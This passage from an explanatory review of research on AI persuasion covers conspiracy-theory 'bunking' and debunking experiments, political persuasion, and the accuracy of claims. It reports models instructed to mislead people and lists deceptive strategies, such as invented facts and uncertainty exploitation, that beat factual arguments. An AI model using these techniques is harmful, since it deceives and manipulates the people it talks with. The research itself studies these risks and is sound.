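| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the models increased belief in conspiracy theories by more than GPT-4o had. When the researchers told them to debunk the theories instead, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini at debunking them, so the three models showed no consistent advantage for truth.

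More than four in five of Grok's and Gemini's claims were false, a far higher share than GPT-4o's. Yet they don't seem to have been more persuasive than Claude, which made about half as many false claims as either and had the largest effect. Three models are too few to show a pattern, though, and they differ in many other ways. The researchers didn't test these models under a truth constraint, so nobody can calculate S for them. The estimate of a third to two-fifths applies to GPT-4o, and models that make false claims as often as Grok and Gemini could lose more persuasiveness under that constraint.

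OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead. It argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused to take part in another 15.6%. People assigned to hear it promote a theory came to believe the theory less.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can build a capable model that behaves much as GPT-4o did under the truth constraint, without being told to. The other three models show that ordinary safety training doesn't guarantee this behavior. We can learn little from GPT-5.2's result about how persuasive a truthful argument for a conspiracy theory can be, because the model so rarely made one.

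### Large shifts, ratings and trust

Debunking produced more very large changes of belief than bunking did, in the fourth experiment as well as the earlier ones. Where the average effects were about the same, debunking must also have left more people who moved only a little or in the wrong direction. This may be because a good debunking can settle the matter for someone by explaining the detail that bothered them, while bunking mostly adds to their suspicion. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing the largest changes of belief.

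Participants didn't rate the model lower for misleading them. In the GPT-4o experiments, those in the bunking condition rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those in the debunking condition did, and about equally biased. Their trust in AI also rose more. These differences were smaller under the truth constraint but didn't disappear. Bunking also slightly increased people's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, and debunking slightly reduced it.

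Some of this may be because bunking is more pleasant to listen to. The participants were already half-inclined to believe their theory, and a partner who gives reasons for it is easier to get on with than one who argues against it. The result is also less secure than it first appears, because one sentence in the July version reports higher ratings for the debunking model when all four experiments are pooled. That sentence conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion and may be a mistake.

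Of the traits the researchers examined, attitudes to AI best predicted how easily people were persuaded. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. Frequent users of AI were more resistant, and more educated people were slightly more resistant. Political views, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how far people moved.

### What a correction can undo

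The researchers couldn't ethically leave people believing a conspiracy theory that an AI had just talked them into, so after each bunking conversation a second AI introduced itself and corrected what the first had said. It had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and it was prompted to address every incorrect point in its opening message. Participants could reply up to ten times or leave after one message, and then they rated their belief again.

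After the correction, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also followed debunking conversations with a correction, and the effect of the debunking persisted. This suggests the corrections didn't simply make people distrust whatever they had heard first.

These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, answered the exact arguments the person had heard, and came from an AI with information about how the first one had been trying to mislead them. Someone who reads a misleading answer at home may never find out that it was misleading. If they later see an article about the same theory, it probably won't address the particular facts that persuaded them.

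Because the researchers corrected participants immediately, they also couldn't measure how long a belief raised by bunking would last. There is better evidence on how long beliefs stay lowered after an AI has lowered them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The effect of bunking might last as long, or it might fade as people encounter opposing arguments.

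### What people were willing to post

The truth had its clearest advantage in what participants would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. Five LLMs rated how far each post supported the theory, and the researchers checked these ratings against human judgement. In the simplest analysis, a person counted as willing to share a post if they rated the likelihood above 50.

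After debunking, the proportion of participants willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one against it rose by 22.2 points. Bunking had much less effect. Willingness to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after people talked to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and about 4 after Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Willingness fell by 20.8 points after people talked to GPT-5.2, which had mostly argued against the theory.

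In conversations where the model did as it was told, debunking changed what people would post roughly three times as much as bunking did. The paper's ratio for all conversations is 28 to 1, but it is that large mainly because it includes GPT-5.2's refusals, which cancelled out much of the effect of the other models' bunking.

The models that complied moved belief by similar amounts in both directions, so a difference in belief doesn't explain the gap. Debunking made people less inclined to post in favour of the theory even when it hadn't lowered their belief. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Someone who has heard good objections to a theory may not post about it, even if they still think it could be true.

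Participants may also have been reluctant to show researchers a post promoting a conspiracy theory. The researchers argue against this kind of explanation by noting that the same people readily reported believing the theory more. But admitting to a suspicion on a rating scale is less embarrassing than writing a post in support of it, so the argument isn't conclusive. If the result holds outside the experiment, it would slow the spread of false beliefs from person to person, but the person who talked to the AI could still act on a belief without posting about it.

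### How far to trust the fact-checker

The figures for how much each model lied depend on the automated fact-checker, Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Tests of similar systems suggest that it will sometimes be wrong. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated misinformation about false claims circulating online, sometimes after Full Fact had published a check of them.

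Fact-checking was probably easier in the conspiracy experiments than in NPR's test. Most of the theories are old and widely discussed online, whereas NPR's stories had all appeared within the previous eight months. NPR also asked questions that contained a false premise, while the researchers asked Sonar Pro directly whether a claim was accurate. Still, a conversation about the Kennedy assassination can depend on an obscure memo or witness that few reliable sites mention.

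Random mistakes by the fact-checker would make accurate and inaccurate conversations harder to tell apart, and would put some conversations in the top quarter by accident. A consistent bias would be worse. The fact-checker might mark down a true claim because most pages that mention it debunk the theory it belongs to, which would make bunking look more dishonest than it was. It might also accept an invented detail because it sounds like real ones. Neither problem affects the measured drop from 11.9 points to 4.8, which comes entirely from participants' ratings.

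### Whether conspiracy theories are typical falsehoods

Conspiracy theories may respond to evidence differently from other false beliefs. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that they are "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most of them are implausible and the true account makes more sense once people hear it. A more ordinary falsehood, such as a wrong figure for what a government spends on foreign aid, might be harder to correct because it doesn't sound strange. If Rand is right, the results probably overstate how persuasive the truth is in general. Unconstrained bunking would also look more worrying, since GPT-4o could promote even implausible theories as effectively as it debunked them.

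The well-known theories also come with decades of published rebuttals, as Rand acknowledges in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether debunking depends on this material by studying theories about events that had only just happened. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another shortly after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In total, 1,514 adults who held conspiracy beliefs about these events talked to a debunking AI, read a sheet of 15 facts with sources, or chatted with an AI about cats and dogs. The debunking AI still reduced belief, although investigators knew little at that point and the AI sometimes had to admit there wasn't enough information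 to draw a conclusion. The experiments didn't include an AI arguing for the theories, so they don't show whether a persuader limited to true claims could promote a theory this new.

An AI that is told not to lie can still argue for older conspiracy theories by selecting from the odd but true details that believers have spent decades collecting. It might struggle to do the same for a new theory, which has fewer such details, or for the many ordinary falsehoods that have none. True facts would do little, for example, to convince someone that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The persuasive effect that remained when the AI was told not to lie may therefore be larger than misleading people with true statements would achieve for most false claims, and a persuader arguing for those claims would depend more on lies.

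Some of the theories may be true. Participants chose their own, and one common topic was the origin of COVID-19, where scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. An AI that gives true evidence for a laboratory leak may be misleading people or making a reasonable case for one side of an open question, and a rise in belief doesn't show which it is doing.

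## Facts, volume and accuracy in political persuasion

On most political issues, unlike most conspiracy theories, both sides have plenty of true facts to use. Someone arguing for or against a higher minimum wage can cite real studies, so restricting an AI to accurate claims should reduce its persuasiveness less than it did when GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories. But in the largest experiments on political persuasion, AI systems were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were wrong in those cases.

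This leaves it unclear whether evidence changes people's minds because it is true or because there is a lot of it. In this section, "deceptive" means inaccurate, except in one test where researchers told a model to make things up.

### Why asking for facts worked best

Hackenburg and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* in December 2025. They counted 76,977 participants across three experiments, but some people took part in more than one, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants discussed 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. The smallest AI models tested could run on a laptop, and the largest were among the most advanced of early 2025.

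For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others described a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values ("moral reframing"), or drawing out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"). The "information prompt" told the model to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

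The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, about 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic version. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. These techniques may still work for human persuaders, since people may doubt that an AI can sympathise with them. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people feared would make AI persuasion especially powerful, added only 0.43 points on average.

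### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). On this estimate, a model making 20 claims would move opinion 3 points further than one making 10.

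They also estimated how much of the difference between their experimental conditions the number of claims could explain. A condition here means a particular combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation. They compared three ways of predicting people's opinions after a conversation. The baseline used people's earlier opinions and which experiment they were in, the second prediction added the number of claims expected in that condition, and the third also added the best available estimate of how persuasive the condition was. The share that claims explain is, in effect,

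(R² with claims − baseline R²) ÷ (R² with best estimate − baseline R²)

where R² is the proportion of the variation in opinions that a prediction accounts for. The result was 44% across all conditions, and 75% for models that AI companies had trained for release themselves.

These percentages apply to the differences in persuasiveness between conditions, so they don't mean that facts produced 44% of the persuasive effect. If every model had made exactly ten claims per conversation, the number of claims would explain none of the differences between conditions, even if the claims had produced the entire persuasive effect.

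The percentages also don't show that volume alone was responsible. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but not the number of claims, and the information prompt asked for facts that were high-quality as well as numerous. A model following it may have chosen more relevant evidence or explained it better. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect.

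### What happened to accuracy

The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The share was lower when they told the most persuasive models to concentrate on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

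GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 without it. If we round these to 25 and 10, a conversation contained about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the prompt, compared with 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims without it. The prompt led to about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that a model starts with the facts it reproduces most reliably and turns to more obscure or doubtful ones when it has to keep producing more.

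Training a model to be persuasive also made it less accurate. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, whether or not it was true. When the researchers applied this method to Meta's openly available Llama models, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

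The number of claims rose by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, far less than the 2.32 points the researchers measured. The 0.30 estimate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to training. If it does, most of the improvement came from something else, such as choosing better claims or wording them better.

*Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), an announcement from LSE, one of the universities involved, overgeneralizes in saying that the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A different kind of training, in which models learned to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without significantly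 changing persuasion. Accuracy fell in particular cases, such as when the researchers asked for more facts or selected replies for their persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

### Whether false claims persuaded more than true ones

The models could have become less accurate because false claims are more persuasive, or because they made more mistakes while looking for things to say. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. The model told to fabricate was 0.73 points less persuasive, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157). The researchers take this as some evidence that false claims were a by-product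 of trying to persuade people rather than the reason the models succeeded.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed what the model did. Even if each conversation contained 20 claims, an increase of 2.5 percentage points would add only one inaccurate claim for every two conversations. Telling this model to lie was a poor way to make it more persuasive, since the p-value implies that the gain was probably no more than about 0.3 points. But the test didn't measure how persuasive a larger number of well-chosen lies would be.

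The researchers also compared all their conditions to see whether those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. They found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments, so false claims were not reliably more persuasive than true ones.

If false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, they still produced part of the effect. The researchers estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive models, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. At 0.30 points each, the nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points.

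A truthful persuader would lose those 2 points only if it had no true claims to use instead. S, the share of the effect that depends on freedom to make false claims, would then be about 0.13 (2 ÷ 15.9). On a subject like housing policy, with plenty of evidence on each side, the persuader could probably replace the false claims with true ones, and S would be close to zero. Both figures are well below the third to two-fifths estimated for GPT-4o's arguments in favour of conspiracy theories, but they are rough because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare their models with versions under a truth constraint.

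### Three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change how people intended to vote in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and the researchers had told the AI to stay truthful.

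In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the AI supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points in her direction.

Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to choose a candidate when the AI argued for that candidate than when it argued for the opponent, with 95% confidence intervals.

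| Election | Candidate further to the left | Candidate further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) | Trump: 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney: 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Pierre Poilievre: 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski: 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | Karol Nawrocki: 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the right. If voters could spot those claims, the AI should have been less persuasive for these candidates. It gained them fewer votes in the United States and Poland, but in Canada it gained Poilievre slightly more than Carney. The intervals for the two candidates overlap in every country. This is roughly what we would expect if accuracy made little difference, but it is weak evidence because the candidates also differed in popularity and in how much people already knew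 about them.

In a commentary on the study quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the difference in accuracy to imbalances in what the models "know". The text that models learn from may contain more false claims from one side's supporters, or less reliable information supporting that side's policies. The automated fact-checking could also explain part of the difference if it relied on sources that lean one way. The researchers had told the AI to be truthful, so its inaccurate claims are probably mistakes rather than lies.

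### Taking the facts away

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some versions of the AI not to use facts and evidence. They randomly assigned people to these versions, so this is a more direct test of whether facts matter than counting the claims in each conversation. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.20 percentage points after a normal conversation with the AI supporting him, but by only 2.46 points, about a third as much, when the AI was told not to use facts.

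They found no significant difference of this kind for Carney or for either Polish candidate. That may be because a change of vote is a crude measure, since someone can warm noticeably to a candidate and still intend to vote for the opponent. The researchers also divided the Polish participants among four versions of the AI, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in Poland.

The Poilievre result shows that facts can matter a great deal, but not that they have to be true. The case where facts clearly made a difference was the AI's argument for Poilievre, and it made more inaccurate claims there than when it supported Carney.

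In *Just the Facts*, the follow-up to their original experiment on debunking conspiracy theories, Costello, Pennycook and Rand also told an AI to persuade people without facts or evidence. The AI lost most of its effect, whereas shorter replies had worked about as well as long ones. For debunking, the content of the replies seems to matter more than their length. This may be less true of opinions about taxes or immigration, which facts alone can't settle because they depend partly on values.

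### Holding the AI to human speed

Researchers can also test the importance of volume by letting the AI use facts but limiting how much it says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes such an experiment, which compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters in written conversations about British policy. The debaters had researched the issues in advance, and each had practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them in an earlier experiment and see what it would have written in their place.

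The researchers restricted one version of the AI to writing messages about as long as the debaters' and waiting about as long before sending them. In the table, the debaters' number of claims comes from the reported increase after coaching, and the restricted AI's persuasive effect comes from its difference from the unrestricted version.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Claims per conversation | Change in opinion |
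|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | About 14 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | About 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | About 10 points |

The restrictions removed the AI's whole advantage over the debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The researchers conclude that AI was more persuasive because it could provide more information in the same conversation. People's ratings support this explanation. With the restrictions, their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

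But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Coaching increased the number of claims the debaters made by 54% without significantly improving their results. Human persuaders may get more out of each claim, or persuade people in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

The restrictions also gave people more time to think. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each short message has time to consider it and may think of an objection before the next one arrives. This is harder when almost 300 words appear at once. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to examine its claims. The result could therefore mean that more evidence changes people's minds, or that people are easier to persuade when they can't keep up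 with it.

Across 13 groups of conversations with human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims had changed people's minds, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. However, there were only 13 groups, and those with more claims usually had more accurate ones too, so the difference may not mean much.

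People were also very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from conversations with many inaccurate claims as from those with many accurate ones.

### Good news for reason, or a Gish gallop

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the two studies published in *Science* and *Nature*. He argues that they show AI persuades people as other people do, with evidence and argument, and has no secret psychological technique for controlling them. Voters on both sides of a bitter American election listened to opposing arguments and changed their views a little. He expects people to lose trust in unreliable models, and thinks the side whose case best fits the truth will have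 an advantage in the long run.

Stafford's interpretation has good support in the finding that facts worked better than storytelling, moral appeals or personalisation. But part of the result came from the researchers' instructions. As he notes, Lin and colleagues told their models to argue respectfully and with evidence. He also plays down how persuasive the models were, and says they did not clearly outperform a fixed written message. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed opinion between 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

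A less flattering comparison is with the Gish gallop, a debating tactic named after the creationist Duane Gish. The speaker makes so many claims so quickly that an opponent can't answer them all, because refuting a claim takes much longer than making it. Petrova (2025) doesn't use the term in *AI can change political opinions*, but she describes something similar when she writes that AI succeeds by "overwhelming users with factual—and sometimes fabricated—information".

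Comparing the AI's messages to a Gish gallop is partly unfair, because most of the AI's claims were accurate, whereas a Gish gallop usually depends on weak or false ones. Participants could also reread the messages and question the AI about them, which an audience at a live debate can't do. But 25 or more claims in a conversation of about ten minutes are far more than anyone could check.

There is also a problem with treating the number of claims as evidence. According to Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs,

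odds after hearing the claims = odds before × (probability of hearing them if the position is right ÷ probability of hearing them if it is wrong)

If a model can produce 25 claims for whichever side it is told to support, it is equally likely to produce them whether that side is right or wrong, so the number of claims should not change anyone's mind. The content of the individual claims may still be good evidence. If rents really did fall in a city after it allowed more building, that is relevant to whether other cities should do the same, even if the AI mentioned it only because of its instructions.

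It therefore matters why making more claims persuades more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In either case, people would be responding to what the claims say, as Stafford believes they do. But people may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering each one, which is how a Gish gallop works. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could do so by adding true but irrelevant claims to an argument. If these made it more persuasive, people would be responding at least partly to the number of claims.

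How long the effects lasted provides slight, indirect evidence against the Gish gallop explanation. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade sooner, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its influence should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (about 14% remained), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (about 5% remained). However, the remaining effects were too small to compare precisely.

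Stafford's prediction that people will stop trusting inaccurate models is harder to defend, at least in the short term. A false claim can reduce trust only if people discover that it is false, and participants in these experiments rarely seemed to notice. They might find out later from a news report or a friend, but the single conversations in these experiments can't show how often.

Whether people end up better informed also depends on what they would otherwise have heard. An AI that gets a fifth of its claims wrong could inform them better than a misleading campaign leaflet but worse than a careful newspaper article. Some of the AI models that competed with the debaters were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

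DeliberationBench, an experiment with 4,088 participants, uses public deliberation as a standard for judging whether AI influences people for the better. It compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI with how they change after organised deliberation, in which members of the public typically read balanced information about an issue, discuss it in groups and question experts. The AI conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberation did. This gives some support to Stafford's view, because people who were merely overwhelmed by a flood of claims would have no particular reason to shift in that direction.

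But the comparison can't show that the individual claims were true or that people had weighed them, since someone can reach the same conclusion as a well-informed group for bad reasons. It is also less informative about an AI told to support one side. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models which position to argue for, and if two such positions are direct opposites, deliberation can favour at most one.

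## Logical reasoning compared with deceptive techniques

If people sometimes take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, they may also accept a bad argument because it looks like a good one. Researchers have tested this by comparing honest reasoning with invented evidence, faulty logic and manipulative tactics. The definition of "deceptive" again varies between experiments.

### When the quality of an argument matters

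In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people respond to good reasoning. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are able and motivated to do this take the "central route" and judge the message by its arguments. People who lack the knowledge, time or interest take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as how confident or expert the speaker seems. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds that opinions formed by the central route last longer and are harder to change.

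For example, a patient about to have an operation might read every line of a leaflet about it, while a visitor in the waiting room notices only that a professor wrote it. A weak argument in the leaflet should put off the patient but not the visitor.

This suggests that sound arguments should beat deceptive ones when people think carefully, though careful thinking doesn't expose every kind of fault. Readers can tell from the text alone that a conclusion doesn't follow, but to notice a false premise they have to know something about the subject or look it up. So careful readers are probably harder to fool with bad logic than with invented facts.

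### Anthropic's four prompts

An early comparison of reasoning with deception comes from Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had five Claude models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims, such as that emotional AI companions need regulation. They gave each model four different prompts:

- make a compelling case to someone undecided, sceptical or opposed
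- write as an expert persuader, mixing logic, emotion and credibility
- use convincing logical reasoning
- make the most convincing argument possible, with freedom to invent facts, statistics and sources

People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. Arguments written with the deceptive prompt were the most persuasive overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, though the prompts' effects varied by model. Most people either kept their original rating or moved up by one point.

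Anthropic takes the result as a sign that people may not check the information they read. But the deceptive prompt also mentioned facts, statistics and sources, which the logical reasoning prompt did not. The deceptive prompt may have done better because it led the model to include more evidence, true or false. The political experiments weakly support this explanation, since telling a model to fabricate made it no more persuasive than asking it for facts.

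The choice of issues probably helped the deceptive prompt too. The researchers picked subjects that people hadn't discussed much, such as ethical rules for space exploration, so readers knew little that could help them spot an invented statistic. In a control condition, people read arguments against undeniable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and their opinions barely moved.

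The study also tested only single short messages, so readers couldn't ask for a source or raise an objection as they could in a conversation. Only three people rated each argument, and some may have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. Nobody measured whether the changes lasted or affected what people did.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested invented statistics in a back-and-forth debate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a 51% chance of shifting a person's opinion when it combined invented statistics with personalised arguments, compared with 32% for a fixed text written by a human. This is weak evidence because the study had only 33 participants. The two conditions also differed in author, format and level of personalisation, so the comparison can't show how much the false statistics contributed.

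### Explanations for true and false headlines

An AI can also state a conclusion without arguing for it, so researchers can measure how much an explanation adds. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured this with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, using true and false news headlines. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could revise their rating.

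Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were wrong. "Deceptive" here means that the AI argued for the wrong verdict.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives these estimates of how far the deceptive AI moved people on the five-point scale.

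| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The deceptive AI's explanations made people more likely to believe false headlines and doubt true ones. But its verdict alone produced about 70% of the total effect (0.71 of 1.03 points for false headlines and 1.72 of 2.44 for true ones), so most of the effect required no reasoning, good or bad. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, people treated the AI's verdict as a peripheral cue.

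The earlier paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional.

However, as in the quiz experiments, the deceptive side may simply have had more room to shift ratings. Someone who sensibly rates a false headline 2 out of 5 can lower that rating by only one point but raise it by three. The researchers also didn't preregister this comparison.

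### Valid and invalid explanations

Danry and colleagues also assessed whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation was true, the verdict had to be right.

One headline in the study was about Newsmax, a conservative American news channel, planning to expand to take advantage of support for Donald Trump and anger at Fox News. GPT-3 explained that the headline was true because Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This argument is invalid because a channel could do both without planning to expand. A reader can see this without knowing who works at Newsmax.

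A valid explanation would need something like an announcement by Newsmax that it was expanding for those reasons. The headline would be true if the announcement was real, but a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether GPT-3 had made it up and would have to check.

Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, by an estimated 0.35 points (p = 0.02). This is close to the 0.32 points that explanations added on average, although the two figures come from different statistical models. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

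This is the experiment's most direct evidence that people respond to reasoning itself, but it isn't strong. Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, some of which may have been easier to believe in the first place. The invalid explanations may also have failed to persuade because they were off topic, which is easier to notice than a logical gap. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, describes them as unrelated to the headline.

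The participants took a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. Their scores made no significant difference to how far the AI's deceptive feedback swayed them. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were even slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

The elaboration likelihood model seems to predict the opposite, since these people should have been better able to judge an argument. But a headline usually reports an event, and reflection can't reveal whether an organisation made a particular announcement last week. People can also rate their own knowledge highly without knowing the relevant fact.

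### Eight kinds of deception

Yeo and colleagues compared a wider range of deceptive techniques. They collected 3,360 deceptive arguments by 20 models, including those from the Anthropic study. Human and AI coders identified the techniques in the arguments, and experts then grouped the techniques into eight strategies. Four imitate logic (information manipulation, uncertainty exploitation, logical fallacies and topic manipulation). Three appeal to emotion or conformity (emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms and manipulative framing). The last, authority misuse, relies on fake or irrelevant experts.

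The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write new messages and randomly assigned 602 people to ten groups of about 60 to read them. Eight groups read messages that used a single strategy, and another read messages that combined three. A control group read messages that relied only on facts, which let the researchers compare the deceptive strategies with accurate argument as well as with each other.

Each person read ten messages on topics such as lab-grown meat and space tourism. Half supported the person's existing view and half opposed it. The table shows how often opinion moved at all in the intended direction for the four strategies that did significantly better when opposing the person's view.

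| Strategy | What it involves | Success when supporting the person's view | Success when opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Inventing facts or presenting real data selectively | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeping the main claim vague and leaving opponents to disprove it | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | Citing fake, misquoted or irrelevant experts | 27.0% | 39.7% |
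| Topic manipulation | Changing the subject or attacking opponents | 27.3% | 39.0% |

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from opposing messages having more room to change a rating.

When the message opposed a person's view, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation each changed opinion significantly more than factual messages did (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers report no such advantage for the other strategies. Messages that combined three strategies were no more persuasive than the best single strategy.

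Logical fallacies were not among the strategies that were more persuasive than factual arguments. This fits the idea that readers are better at noticing an invalid conclusion than a made-up figure. The success of uncertainty exploitation fits less well, because leaving opponents to disprove a claim is also bad reasoning, which readers could in principle have noticed.

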